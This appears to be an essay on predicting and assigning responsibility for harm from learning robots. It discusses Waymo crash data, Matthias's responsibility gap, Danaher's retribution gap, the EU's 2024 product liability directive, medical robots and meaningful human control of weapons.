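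Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an outside analysis also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer of all crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

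This record is evidence that people can make well-founded predictions about machines that learn. If conditions stay the same, Waymo can expect about seven injury crashes in the next ten million miles, though it cannot say which car will crash or where. A city can use that estimate when it decides whether to let the cars in.

The prediction covers only conditions like those in the record. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the failures at closed lanes that led to California's freeway ban. The cities it covers get no appreciable snow. The record also combines many versions of the software, and a new version may behave differently. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, likewise limits its results to the driverless vehicles it studied.

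### Does the argument prove too much?

Human judgement depends on induction too. A hospital that hires a nurse relies on her exams and references, a sample of her past behaviour, and nobody can prove that her future patients will resemble the ones she trained with. If unprovable background hypotheses were a reason to keep robots off the ward, they would also rule out nurses. Marino and Tamburrini practically invite this objection when they compare the robot's inferences with those of human learners and scientists.

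The objection works against anyone who would reject learning robots merely because their makers cannot prove that the robots will behave well. It is weaker against Marino and Tamburrini, who doubt only that the manual can contain a guarantee. Hospitals do not guarantee how their nurses will behave either. They decide on evidence, which can be better or worse for a robot than the evidence they have about a person.

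People know from long experience how other people go wrong. A head nurse knows that a tired colleague may misread a label, and can ask her afterwards what happened. But few people would have expected a robot arm to reach for the soup when told to fetch the sauce. A bad rule may also be running in ten thousand robots at once, while a nurse's bad habit affects only her own patients. However, robots can be tested more thoroughly than nurses. Each model in Chen and colleagues' study went through 13,400 trials, which no nurse could do, and engineers can repeat a robot's trial with just one thing changed.

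For more on induction, Marino and Tamburrini refer readers to Tamburrini's paper on Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their theories rather than pile up favourable cases. A robot maker could apply this advice by running fewer trials in its tidy test apartment and more with dim lights, blocked cameras and misleading instructions. A robot that passed might still fail in the buyer's kitchen, but the maker would have better grounds for thinking the robot's success did not depend on good lighting.

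## Assigning responsibility and deciding whether to deploy

Even a maker that knows roughly how often its learning robot will hurt someone can't predict when or how it will happen. The victim will want somebody to be held responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

### Matthias's argument

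Matthias starts from the operating manual, as Marino and Tamburrini later did. The manufacturer hands control of a machine to the operator by stating what it does in normal use, and the operator is then responsible for what she does with it. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

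Learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can write a complete manual for them. In one example, Matthias imagines a version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its own gait. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around the apartment it injures a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect that it would.

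Marino and Tamburrini set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The programmers, makers and users of a learning robot may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use.
2. So none of them has full control over the chain of events that leads from building the robot to an injury.
3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it (the control requirement).
4. So none of them is responsible for the injury, and since nobody else is either, there is a responsibility gap.

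One problem is that people can sometimes control what they can't predict. The maker of the robot dog may not know which gait it will learn, but could still limit it to walking pace. Matthias might reply that this isn't full control, since a slow dog can still trip someone. But people rarely have full control over what they are responsible for. A driver who takes an icy bend too fast is responsible for the crash, although she didn't control the ice. She would be excused too if the control requirement meant full control, but if it means only some control, the dog's maker may well meet it.

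Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions. He writes in a footnote that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help assign responsibility. But such a figure can help someone decide whether to install an elevator, just as Waymo's crash record can help a city decide whether to allow the company's cars.

### Who pays when nobody was in control

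Marino and Tamburrini agree with Matthias that learning robots are hard to predict, but they reject his use of the control requirement. They accept that philosophers usually rely on it in arguments about moral responsibility but point out that courts often assign responsibility without it. Parents sometimes have to pay for damage done by their children, pet owners for damage done by their pets, and factory owners for damage done by their workers. Producers can be liable to consumers even though the causal connection is less direct than in these cases.

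"Robot ethics: a view from the philosophy of science" applies to producers the Latin maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, roughly "whoever takes the benefit should bear the burden." On this principle, a company that expects to profit from robots should pay for the injuries they cause, whether or not it could have prevented a particular one. It can do this without predicting individual accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a maker has 10,000 robots in homes and expects them to cause 20 injuries a year, costing €15,000 each. It can cover the cost by charging €30 a year per robot. Buyers, who also get much of the benefit, then bear much of the burden.

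The example of producers works better against Matthias than the example of parents. The parents whom Marino and Tamburrini describe have failed to educate or supervise their children properly, and parents have some control over that. But a producer may have to pay for an exploding bottle even if its quality control was excellent.

The reply therefore succeeds against Matthias's claim about legal liability, which he mostly treats together with moral responsibility. But Marino and Tamburrini concede that the alleged gap "concerns moral responsibility ascriptions only", and still conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. Both statements can be true only if finding someone to pay is enough to close a gap. Finding someone to pay takes care of the victim's medical bills but doesn't settle whether anyone wronged her.

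### Is anyone to blame?

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that there is a gap that compensation can't fill. He agrees that the law can compensate victims, for example through liability without fault or social insurance funds, but his concern is punishment. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and experiments suggest that they punish in proportion to how blameworthy they think the person is. As robots take over more tasks, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot can't deserve punishment, because it lacks the necessary moral capacities, and its makers don't deserve it unless they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. People will therefore look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

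Danaher neither objects to robots on these grounds nor claims that society urgently needs to fill the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to care about it even if one doesn't want retribution. When engineers and managers have a legitimate excuse for whatever goes wrong, they have less incentive to prevent it. Having to pay compensation may not give them that incentive either, because a rich company can easily afford it.

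One answer is that somebody did control the decision to release a machine whose behaviour they knew was unpredictable. Matthias comes close to this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without advertising their dangers, but he calls this a different point. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the idea more seriously. They think a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain what it will do. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions.

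I think this answer works when the release was unreasonable. But suppose the maker tested its robot carefully, limited its speed and had good evidence that it would prevent more falls than it caused. Then releasing it was probably right, and nobody is to blame if it knocks someone over. Danaher would still call this a retribution gap, since the victim may want somebody punished. But no wrongdoer has escaped blame, and the same is true of many ordinary accidents.

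### The visitor's broken wrist

In the earlier example, a household robot learned that a hallway was usually empty, began to move through it faster and broke a visitor's wrist. Suppose the owner had hired a trainer to teach it the household's routines. On Matthias's view, no one involved would be responsible, because no one could have predicted the collision. Even the trainer couldn't have foreseen what the robot would learn after she left.

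Marino and Tamburrini see the maker as the obvious party to pay compensation, because it profits from selling robots that learn. The owner is like a pet owner and might have to pay part of it. The trainer is more like a tutor, who may be liable for neglecting a child's education. These analogies don't determine how to divide the compensation, so legislators would have to decide.

Who deserves blame depends on what each of them did. The maker could have set a speed limit that learning couldn't override. If it left this out to make the robot look more impressive, it is to blame. The owner isn't to blame unless she kept using the robot after seeing it nearly hit people. The trainer is to blame if she rewarded fast deliveries around a blind corner without considering that someone might step out. If all three took reasonable care, the visitor may be owed money even though no one wronged her.

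### The European Union's new liability rules

European law is moving towards Marino and Tamburrini's answer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

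The visitor would still have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. This could be very hard when the robot follows a learned rule, so the directive eases the burden of proof. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, without explaining how the robot's software works. The court must then presume the defect or the link unless the maker proves otherwise.

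Ordinarily a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software still under its control, and the recitals include machine-learning algorithms in this exception. Warnings don't necessarily help either, because listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make a defective product safe. The owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the visitor, although the visitor's own negligence might.

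But unpredictability can still be a defence. A maker isn't liable if it proves that, given the most advanced knowledge available while the robot was under its control, nobody could have discovered the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would learn to speed up in this hallway. A court might instead say that the defect was a design that let the robot learn unsafe speeds at all, which any competent engineer could have discovered. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the second reading. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, though new rules must be limited to specific kinds of product.

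The directive leaves out some of the losses that worried Matthias. In one of his examples, a learning elevator strands an executive, who misses an expensive meeting. The executive would have no claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely economic loss.

The rules apply to products first marketed from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s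 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### Deciding before anyone is hurt

Prospective responsibility includes deciding whether to use a robot at all. Besides the questions about bearable damage and compensation, Marino and Tamburrini ask who benefits from the robots, whether access to them will be fair, and which economic or military interests are behind them. In their view, scientists and engineers owe the public systematic assessments of risks and benefits, warnings when something is wrong, and research into better learning methods. But they don't think experts should decide alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci support this with an example from medicine. Courts have moved away from relying exclusively on doctors' opinions about malpractice, partly because those opinions may reflect the profession's interests.

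Edoardo Datteri, Tamburrini's co-author on health care robots, separates the decision to use a robot from the question of who will be legally responsible for any harm. The two can still affect each other, since using a robot might be acceptable only if the law guarantees compensation. He illustrates the difference with two medical robots.

The da Vinci is a surgical robot that reproduces a surgeon's hand movements. If a bolt works loose or the program has a bug, the robot may move differently from the surgeon's hands and injure the patient. Datteri thinks existing law can handle most cases like this, and preventing them is largely a familiar engineering problem in his view.

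The Lokomat raises a less familiar problem. This motorised frame moves patients' legs on a treadmill to help them relearn to walk, for instance after a stroke. It can move exactly as its engineers predicted and still do harm, because its long-term effect depends on how the patient's nervous system responds. Researchers found that it restricts the pelvis and produces abnormal patterns of muscle activity. Restricting movement can help patients early in their recovery, so this isn't necessarily bad. But deciding whether months of such training are good for someone requires a theory of how people recover, as well as one of how the robot moves. That would be true even if the robot learned from a human therapist, because someone would still have to make assumptions about what good therapy looks like.

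Liability rules are of limited use here because a patient who ends up walking slightly worse than she might have will probably never know it, let alone prove it in court. Datteri thinks it reasonable to believe that cutting health care costs is one of the main motives for medical robotics. If so, the clinic may save money while the patient bears the risk. By the maxim about benefits and burdens, the clinics and robot makers should at least pay for the long-term trials.

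### Human control of weapons and surgical robots

Tamburrini had already studied the limits of prediction in weapons. In *Intelligent machines and warfare*, Cordeschi and Tamburrini (2005) took up a warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). After the Second World War, Wiener argued against military uses of learning machines because of what he thought they could and couldn't learn. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he worried that a machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

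Cordeschi and Tamburrini strengthen Wiener's case by analysing how machines learn from examples. One difficulty is that games and exercises may not resemble the next war. They then extend the case to the "other things being equal" conditions in models of adaptive behaviour, which are especially likely to fail in war. Engineers can rearrange a factory to suit a robot, but an enemy has every reason to rearrange the battlefield so that the robot fails.

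Tamburrini later gave limits on prediction as one of several reasons for keeping weapons under meaningful human control, which roughly means that people must know enough about a system, and have enough power over it, to answer for what it does. In a 2020 review with the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, he also discussed the laws of war, responsibility, the dignity of the victims and the risk to international stability. He had applied the idea to surgery in a 2019 paper with Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues, which proposes that the form of human control should depend on how autonomous the robot is and the conditions it works in. Soft tissue, for example, shifts and deforms in ways that bone doesn't.

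The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller raised a serious objection to the responsibility part of the weapons argument. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Simpson and Müller hold that the same can be true of intelligent machines if using them reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and meets the strictest tolerance for failure that is technically feasible. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, insisting on human control just to have someone to blame would mean more civilian deaths.

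This is a good reply to anyone who would ban such weapons only because no one may be to blame for the harm they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the reply assumes people can set reasonable standards for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. The difficulty is greater for weapons. Engineers can estimate the loads on a bridge and inspect it for decades, but an army would have to show that its weapon meets the tolerance against an enemy who is looking for situations that nobody tested.
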